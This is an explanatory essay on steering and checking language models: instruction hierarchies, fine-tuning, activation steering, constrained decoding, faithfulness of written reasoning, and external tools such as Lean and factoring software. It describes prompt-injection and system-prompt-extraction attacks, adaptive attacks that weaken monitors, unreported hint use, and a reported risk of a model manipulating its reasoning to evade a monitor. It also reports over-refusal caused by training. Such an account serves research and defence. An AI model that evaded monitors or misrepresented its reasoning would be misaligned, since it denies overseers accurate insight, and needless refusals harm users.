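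Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often people make similar requests. They also judged older models by a newer document, which accounts for some of the improvement. The automatic grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also got the top score, so it may have favored its own interpretation of the rules. The prompts were everyday requests and didn't try to trick the models.

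OpenAI doesn't expect training to close the gap completely, because no training process can cover every situation, and a model can give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons. Outsiders may not know which behaviors a company has tested. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, which discusses avoiding damage to data but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model pauses for approval when it should.

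### Ranking instructions by their source

HaikuBot has to choose between two instructions, and training it to be obedient in general doesn't determine which one it should follow. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a fixed ranking, with the system prompt first, the user second and material from tools last. It compared the models of the time to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges.

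Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. In the first kind, the instructions are compatible and the model should follow all of them. The researchers split requests like "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, put the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to reply as it would to the whole request. In the second kind, the instructions conflict and the model should reply as though it had never read the lower-ranking one. In one example, the system prompt is an instruction to list the main verbs in the text that follows. That text is an order to become a greeting bot and output "Howdy, partner!", so the correct reply is "are, output".

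The training improved resistance to system prompt extraction by 63%. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) by more than 30%, although the training data contained no examples of them. But the model sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues also treated every instruction in a tool's output as hostile, which would include Wolfram|Alpha's useful advice on rephrasing a query.

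OpenAI later added a rank for developers between its own system messages and the user. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) turned the ranking into a precise rule.

Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let C₁, C₂ and so on be the replies that satisfy each source, from the highest rank to the lowest. Then

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if any reply is in both sets, and otherwise B_i = B_{i−1}

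HaikuBot's developer allows only replies that are a single haiku, so the model can't fully satisfy a user who asks for three romantic haiku. Read literally, the rule drops the user's whole request, and a haiku about frogs would be acceptable. The sensible reply is one romantic haiku. To find it, the model has to split the request into "romantic", which it can satisfy, and "three", which it can't. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly defines an instruction as the smallest unit of command that influences the model.

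The training pits the model against an attacking model. Each task has a high-ranking instruction, such as "never reveal this PIN", and a short Python program that checks whether a reply obeys it. The attacking model writes a lower-ranking message, tests it on the model in training and revises it. The final version becomes a training example, and the model in training receives a reward for replies that pass the check.

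After this training, GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On conflicts between system messages and developers' instructions, however, it stayed at 86%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success:

| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
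| After training | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with a monitor on its output | 43 | 7.1% |

Other researchers have changed the method or the number of ranks. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training a model to reason about conflicts between system and user prompts before it answers. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks, so a model has to order ten pairs correctly. Models usually learn fewer than five ranks, and nobody knows whether they can generalize to an arbitrary number.

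Many models still don't follow the ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares how eight models handle conflicts between the system prompt and the user over things like formatting and wording. Some models favored the system prompt, some favored the user, and for others the source made no difference.

A long conversation can also make a model less likely to follow the ranking. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, gave Gemma-4-31B a system prompt that told it to answer only in English, then asked for a reply in French. The model obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange came between the two instructions, but it never did so after eight exchanges. Yet when they asked the same model directly whether the instructions conflicted, it almost always answered correctly.

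Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build a monitor that has the model review its own draft and rewrite it if necessary. On three models, the best monitor reduced failures to follow the higher-ranking rule by 81% to 99%. For GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86% against fixed attacks but only 45% against attacks that adapted to the defense.

When a model gets better at ranking instructions by priority, whoever writes the highest-ranking instructions has the most control. For example, a shop can rely more on its refund assistant, but a customer has less power to change what the assistant does.

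### Fine-tuning for one behavior

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. A developer who wants short replies, for instance, collects good short replies and trains on them. To save memory, many developers leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on. If W is one of the network's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices. When W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an add-on of rank 8 holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing the add-on restores the original model.

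Even a small change to the weights can affect unrelated behavior, because the network uses the same weights for everything. For example, the add-ons that Balter and colleagues trained to favor one method of multiplication mostly turned right answers into wrong ones. In *IH-Challenge*, the trained model kept its scores on science and math questions, but its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%. Its score for how well its style suited users fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

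A model can also learn a shortcut instead of the intended behavior. If every training task that includes a password ends in a refusal, the model can get the maximum score by refusing whenever a password appears. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one about a password that isn't confidential. Leaving those tasks out raised the model's average robustness slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but lowered its helpfulness on safety-related conversations from 0.773 to 0.613, so a developer who measured only robustness would have chosen the less helpful model.

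Anthropic also worries about effects on character. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith give the example of training Claude to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't serve the person. They fear that Claude might generalize to caring more about protecting itself than about the person. The example is hypothetical, but it follows from their finding that narrow training often has broad effects.

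### Adding a vector to the internal state

Activation steering changes a model's behavior while it runs, without changing its weights. At each layer, the network represents a token as a long list of numbers, h. The simplest way to steer a model toward formal writing, for example, has three steps.

1. Run the model on formal and informal texts, and record h at one layer.
2. Subtract the average h for the informal texts from the average for the formal ones. The result is a vector v.
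3. During generation, replace h with h + αv at that layer, where α sets the strength.

A simplified case shows what the addition does. Suppose it happens at the last layer, with no rescaling afterward, and w·h is the logarithm of the odds that the next token is "Dear" and not "Hey". Steering raises that logarithm by α(w·v), so it multiplies the odds by

e^(α w·v)

If w·v is 0.5 and α is 4, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, which turns an even chance into 88%. Doubling α raises that to 98%. No finite α gives 100%, so steering can't guarantee an output. The addition also changes the odds between every other pair of tokens whose w isn't at right angles to v, including pairs that have nothing to do with formality. This is one reason strong steering can make text incoherent.

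*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting. On two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, prompting beat all the other methods tested, and fine-tuning came second. The benchmark rates each reply from 0 to 2 on the requested concept, relevance to the question and fluency, then takes the harmonic mean. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero, so a method gets no credit for inserting the concept into a useless reply.

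Newer methods have caught up on that benchmark. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) imitates a prompt's effect on the model's internal state, and its method beat prompting on test sets for both models. However, it made the smaller model's replies noticeably less relevant to the question. Combining a prompt with steering made several models follow instructions more often than a prompt alone, but it also made some of them less coherent.

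*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that steering with sparse autoencoders, which find interpretable directions in h, can also beat simple baselines if the strength α is tuned for each direction. The researchers try 20 strengths per direction and keep the best, while the prompt has nothing to tune. This favors steering unless they chose the strength using questions not used in the comparison.

Steering can also influence which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports that Llama-3.1-8B usually obeyed the user over the system prompt, and that its internal state predicted in advance which it would obey. Steering raised its obedience to the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%, in a test of only four conflicts. Directions chosen mainly for how well they separated the two outcomes did not give comparable control, so finding a direction that predicts a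 model's behavior doesn't guarantee that steering along it will change that behavior.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists other known problems with steering, including lost capabilities and results that vary with the prompt. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) calls it an open question whether anyone can control model behavior systematically and predictably. Users of a commercial chatbot don't have access to steering or to Sun and colleagues' adjustable threshold for tool calls.

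### Blocking tokens that break a format

Constrained decoding falls between internal and external control. An outside program enforces a rule, but it does so inside the loop that generates the text. Before each token, it works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If m(t) is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a blocked one, the new probabilities are

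P′(t) = P(t) · m(t) / Σ P(u) · m(u)

where the sum runs over all tokens u. Suppose a travel site asks a model for the distance from Tokyo to Chicago in kilometers, and its software accepts only a whole number, as in `{"km": 500}`. The model has written `{"km": ` and comes to the next token. With made-up probabilities, the mask works like this:

| Next token | Before | Allowed? | After |
|---|---|---|---|
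| about | 45% | No | 0% |
| 6 | 25% | Yes | 50% |
| 10 | 15% | Yes | 30% |
| 9 | 10% | Yes | 20% |
| ~ | 5% | No | 0% |

The most likely result is now `{"km": 6300}`. It fits the format perfectly and is false, because 6,300 is the distance in miles.

The mask can make a correct answer less likely. Suppose that 80% of the replies beginning with "about" would have given the correct distance, 10,100 kilometers, and that every reply beginning with "10" is correct. Without the mask, the model is right at least 51% of the time (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.15). With the mask, it is right 30% of the time. Developers can reduce this problem by letting the model reason without the mask and applying it only to the final answer. They should also allow an entry such as `null`, because a format that accepts only numbers forces the model to make up a distance when it lacks the information.

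Within its scope, the mask is as strict as a spending cap. It can guarantee that a tool call has every required argument, or that a unit is either "miles" or "kilometers", as long as the program is correct and the model doesn't reach its length limit before finishing the call. It can also force a call by allowing only text that begins one.

### Trained habits and outside checks

The four questions about controllability show how differently these methods work, even though all of them can make a model more obedient.

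| Method | Fix what the system computes? | Fix whether it uses a tool? | Check what it did? | Limit what it may do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and preference training | By asking, and usually | By asking, and usually | Only from tests and outputs | Makes violations rarer |
| Instruction hierarchy | The developer's request usually beats the user's | The same | Written reasoning may show which instruction won | Makes violations rarer, even under attack |
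| Fine-tuning for one behavior | The developer can favor a method, at some risk to accuracy | The developer can reward or penalize calls | By comparing tests before and after | Makes violations rarer, but may add needless refusals |
| Activation steering | No, it only shifts tendencies | It may change the odds | The developer can log v and α, but not their full effect | No |
| Constrained decoding | No, only the form of the answer | Yes | The log can show every blocked token | Yes, if the format can express the limit |

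Training can make a model follow instructions even in cases that nobody foresaw, but only with some probability, while an outside check works every time but only in the cases it covers. Suppose a system prompt forbids a model to reveal the PIN 1234. A program that searches each reply for "1234" will always catch those digits but will miss "twelve thirty-four". A well-trained model may recognize the PIN in words, in French or in a riddle, but it will sometimes reveal the digits themselves.

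Kariyappa and Suh found a failure of this kind. A model's system prompt included an instruction never to output the secret code "noragrets", and a user asked for the system prompt as pseudocode. The model's reasoning included this restriction, but its reply still contained the code, which a one-line text search would have caught.

Guo and colleagues have good evidence for the other half of the comparison. They trained their model only on rules that a Python program could check. When they gave it a written safety policy, which no such program could enforce, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

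Since the two have different gaps, a developer can use both. If a model breaks a rule with probability p, and an outside check catches a share s of the violations, the rest get through at the rate

p · (1 − s)

If p is 1% and s is 90%, 10,000 requests would produce about ten violations, compared with 100 without the check. An attacker who learns what the check looks for can push s toward zero by avoiding it, for example by getting the PIN written in words. The refund cap is harder to evade because every refund request must include an amount.

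Companies face a similar choice when they decide what to train a model to do. Askell and Carlsmith say that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to exploit, while good judgment adapts better to new situations. They generally favor judgment and keep firm rules for cases where mistakes would be very severe. But a firm rule that exists only in a model's training is a learned tendency. The term "hard constraint" describes what the developer intends, and the model may still break the rule.

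### Whether written steps show the real computation

A tool's log records the query and the result, and anyone can run the query again. The closest equivalent inside a model is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If that reasoning reflected the real computation, people could inspect it much as they inspect a log. Anthropic's trace of 36 + 59 has already given a reason to doubt that it does, because the model described carrying the 1 but had added the numbers differently.

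Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, measured how often a model's written steps match the way it reaches its answer. One of their three tasks was multiplying two-digit numbers by the long method. For 47 × 36, the model writes 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410, then adds them to get 1,692. To test whether the model used those lines, the researchers changed one of them, for example from 282 to 285. A model that adds the written numbers now gets 1,695, while one that produces the answer some other way may still write 1,692. They used such cases to train probes to predict from the model's internal state whether the written steps were driving the answer. The probes were right 83% to 91% of the time.

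The table shows the results for multiplication. The last column is calculated from the researchers' counts and includes only cases where the written numbers added up to the model's answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Agreement score (1 is perfect) | Answer came from the written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.7% | 0.587 | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 0.590 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.9% | 0.759 | 77% |

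When Qwen3-8B wrote numbers that added up, they had no effect on its answer nearly 30% of the time. The agreement score is also inflated because it counts a case as agreement when the written numbers don't add up and the model didn't use them. More than half of Llama's cases were of this kind.

Another task added a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a claim that an expert favored a particular answer. When their answers depended on the hint, Llama and Gemma reported this in only 23% to 29% of cases. Across all three tasks, agreement scores ranged from 0.448 to 0.759.

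Training can improve the match. Hong and colleagues rewarded models for agreement as well as accuracy, and agreement rose by an average of 25.5% relative to its starting level with the best method for each task. On the hint task, the models learned to report what they were already doing, while on multiplication they began to compute the answer using the steps they wrote.

The main results come from small models, and larger ones could be better or worse. More capable models aren't necessarily more candid. Hong and colleagues cite a risk assessment in which Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview may be better than the earlier Opus 4.6 at manipulating its written reasoning to get past a monitor.

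For arithmetic, the mismatch matters less than it seems to, because a reader can check each line. If 282 and 1,410 are the right partial products, then 1,692 is the right answer however the model arrived at it, just as the validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on what its author was thinking.

A model's stated reasons for a decision are harder to verify. If a refund assistant writes that it refused a customer because the return was late, the shop can check the date, but it can't tell from the text whether the assistant refused because of the date or because of the customer's rude tone. To find out, the shop would have to change one thing at a time, as Hong and colleagues did with the partial products. It could rerun the case with the same date and a polite message, and see whether the customer gets the refund.

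## Whether tools are a stopgap

People who call tools for language models a stopgap can mean three different things, and each leads to its own prediction.

1. **Models need tools only until they compute well unaided.** If so, stronger models should rely less on outside software.
2. **Models need tools only until they reliably do as they are told.** If so, developers should eventually be able to remove the limits they have built into tools.
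3. **Only the plugin was temporary.** If so, the product should have disappeared while the method survived.

The claim about the product is true. OpenAI shut down the plugin system in April 2024, and ChatGPT can now use Wolfram's software through MCP, with much the same loop as before. The claims about obedience and computation are harder to settle.

### Limits on an obedient model

The Wolfram plugin did not make ChatGPT more obedient, so it could hardly have been a stopgap until models obeyed better. ChatGPT sometimes broke the snake-case rule in the plugin's instructions. When a model disobeys, tools can only limit the damage, as the $100 cap on refunds does.

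Even if the model were perfectly obedient, the shop would still have some reason to keep its cap, because the model would also follow mistaken instructions. If a manager typed a refund limit of $1,000 into the system prompt instead of $100, the model would apply the wrong limit, but the payment service would still block refunds above $100. Shops limit what cashiers can refund for similar reasons, even when they trust the cashiers.

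It is also hard to establish that a model is obedient. Suppose it breaks a rule with probability p, and n independent test runs produce no violations. The highest p that fits this result at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n

The shop would need about 30,000 test runs without a violation to show that its assistant breaks the refund rule less than once in 10,000 requests. The tests would have to resemble what dishonest customers will try, and the shop would have to repeat them after each model update. A programmer can check the cap in the payment service by reading a few lines of code. The cap will block fewer requests as models follow rules more reliably, but removing it would save the shop almost nothing.

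### Wolfram's argument and the case against it

In his February 2026 post, Wolfram recalls that in 2023 it was unclear whether language models would ultimately need tools or would "somehow magically" learn to do deep computation themselves. He still holds that models are broad and humanlike but not precise, and that deep computation isn't what they do. He expects most of the growth in their practical value to come from how people harness and connect them. He thinks developers will eventually adapt pretraining to his company's tool. On this view, the tool is a permanent part of the system, and models can also reason in Wolfram Language.

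Wolfram's post offers no test results, but an argument he made in January 2023, quoted in Stratechery's *ChatGPT Gets a Computer*, is easier to test. He wrote that machine learning may work 95% of the time, but the other 5% "remains elusive". This turned out to be wrong for ordinary multiplication. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in Balter and colleagues' original tests, and began to fail only when they made the numbers much longer. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because any model will get a calculation wrong if it is long enough.

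The opposing view is that better models remove most of the need for tools. Few people seem to defend it openly, though there is evidence for it. Some of the best is Davis's finding that o1-preview without a plugin easily beat GPT-4 with one. Carbone comes fairly close to holding this view, noting that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025 without a separate proof assistant (a program that checks proofs). Carbone calls this a first step toward an AI-based alternative to such programs. But in the same paper, Carbone describes language models as incapable of verification, and reasoning models as systems that write and run Python programs. On that description, reasoning models would still depend on a tool, but one built into the product.

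Much of the disagreement is about which calculations matter. The opponents are largely right about the sums that most people give a chatbot, but a March 2023 Stratechery article suggests why that might not settle the matter. Its writer would have struggled with the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and remarked "that's what computers are for!" People who get better at math usually keep using computers, and often find bigger jobs for them.

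### Two factoring records

Something similar happened in September 2026, when AI helped break the public record for factoring RSA numbers twice in 16 days. The record had stood since 2020. An RSA number is the product of two large secret primes. RSA Security published a list of these numbers in 1991 and offered cash prizes for finding the primes, according to Scientific American.

Eric Lu of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, factored the 260-digit number RSA-260 on 3 September. In *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak-language summary of Lu's account, kjfriedo stresses that the algorithm, the general number field sieve, was not new. The sieve belongs to a family of methods that look for two squares with the same remainder after division by the target number.

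Suppose we want to factor 1,649. Dividing 41² by 1,649 leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43² by 1,649 leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80², so (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. Since 41 × 43 itself leaves 114, we take the difference, 114 − 80 = 34. The greatest common divisor of 34 and 1,649 is 17, which gives 1,649 = 17 × 97.

The sieving stage collects facts like the remainder of 41², and a linear algebra stage works out which of them combine into a square. For RSA-260, sieving produced 8.3 billion distinct facts of a more complicated kind, and the linear algebra involved a matrix with 98.4 billion non-zero entries. The whole job took about 4,900 GPU-days (a GPU is a chip that does many calculations at once). Devin agents helped move an open-source program, CADO-NFS, onto GPUs, tune it and organize the runs. Lu estimates that the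 sieving cost about a tenth as much as it would have with the best methods publicly known before.

On 19 September Stephen Weis factored the larger RSA-896 with Anthropic's Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes much the same division of labor: Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and the software then ran for ten days, using about 30 GPU-years. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the GPUs would otherwise have been idle and that conventional computers still cannot factor the much longer RSA-2048.

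No model could have done this in written reasoning, because just writing down the non-zero entries of the RSA-260 matrix would take 98.4 billion tokens at one token per entry.

These agents used their skill to make an outside program faster, and the program then did more computing than any earlier public effort to factor such a number. The computation claim predicts the opposite. Factoring records are an extreme case, though, because people choose these numbers for being hard to factor, and they are little evidence of how often a chatbot needs a calculator.

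Checking the factorization of RSA-896 is far easier than finding it. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both primes, each 135 digits long, and anyone with a computer can multiply them to check the result without trusting Claude, Weis or the factoring software. A pocket calculator is enough to check the last three digits. The primes end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 = 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

### Software that checks the model's work

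A mathematical proof is usually much harder to check than a factorization. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on open problems, all written by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The announcement doesn't mention whether the model could run programs while it looked for proofs, but OpenAI did use outside software on the finished work. About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to such proofs on the mathematics blog Xena.

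A calculator takes a question and returns an answer, but with a proof checker the model still has to work out the proof itself. The checker takes a statement and a proof, both in a formal language, and either accepts the proof or reports an error.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives the example of proving that the square of an odd number is odd. An odd number has the form n = 2k + 1, so the proof has to supply a whole number m for which n² = 2m + 1. If a model proposes m = 2k² + 2k, Lean confirms that the two sides are equal. Lean rejects the proof if the model proposes m = 2k² + k, because the two sides then differ. Lean uses a small trusted core to check proofs, and other programs can check the same proof independently. The core can have bugs, and Lean's developers had to deal with one in 2026.

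A checker can produce dependable results from an undependable model. If one attempt at a proof succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)^n

If s is 5%, the chance that at least one of 60 attempts works is about 95%, and Lean identifies which one did. The gain is smaller in practice because real attempts at the same problem tend to share mistakes. A calculator given 60 different queries, by contrast, would return 60 exact results with no sign of which query was the right one.

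OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, and Lean catches this kind of error in a proof.

### What a person still has to read

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena gives a deliberately faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed.

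People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If a stray condition limited the theorem to natural numbers below zero, there would be no cases to prove, and Lean would accept a very short proof that shows nothing about the intended theorem.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results in OpenAI's release, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to Xena, 290 theorems have Lean code, but in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper's stated main result is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main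 result.

Reading the statement can itself take a lot of work, because Lean's standard library, Mathlib, lacks many of the definitions used in advanced mathematics. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib before anyone can try to prove it.

Developers would like models to do this reading too. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two open models as judges in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*. They took 800 problems with correct formal statements and made four subtly wrong versions of each statement, all of which compiled in Lean. One judge accepted 8.3% of the wrong versions and the other 9.5%. When both had to agree, they still accepted 5.8%. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.8%, so the two models mostly accepted the same wrong statements. Requiring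 agreement also rejected 40% of the correct statements.

The risk is greatest when the same model both translates a problem and proves the translation. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a system from the startup Axiom in which the model does both in Lean and a separate program checks each step of the proof. If the model mistranslates the problem, the checker will still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" but warn that a rush to formalize everything would more likely do lasting damage than good.

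### Which reasons for delegation will last

Better models weaken some reasons for using a tool and leave others as strong as before.

| Reason to delegate | As models improve |
|---|---|
| Routine arithmetic | Weakens, though a program is often still cheaper |
| Simple algebra | Weakens |
| Long computations | Lasts, but the calculations that need a tool get longer |
| Current data | Lasts |
| Permission to act | Lasts |
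| Independent checking | Lasts, and probably grows |

Better reasoning can't give a model data from after its training ended, such as this afternoon's temperature in Timbuktu. A strong enough model could calculate the dates of eclipses, but not yesterday's closing share price. A tool can supply such data only if its owner keeps its data current. When Stratechery tried the plugin on Tesla in 2023, the share price was right but Wolfram|Alpha's revenue data was out of date.

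A tool that gives a model permission to act doesn't make up for a weakness in the model. An airline seat is booked when the airline's system records the booking, so a model without access to that system can't book one, even if it is more intelligent than GPT-4. The airline also has to decide which bookings to accept, whatever model sends the request.

Independent checking will probably matter more because models can now write far more than people can read. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, which would take a person about five months to read at one line a second without stopping. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

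The lasting reasons support Wolfram's view that models will keep needing tools, but they aren't all reasons to use his tools. CADO-NFS and Lean, for example, are free and open source. Exact arithmetic made the best demonstrations in January 2023, but it is now the weakest reason to connect ChatGPT to Wolfram|Alpha. Better reasons are the company's curated data and its software's ability to check a model's answer without sharing the model's training.
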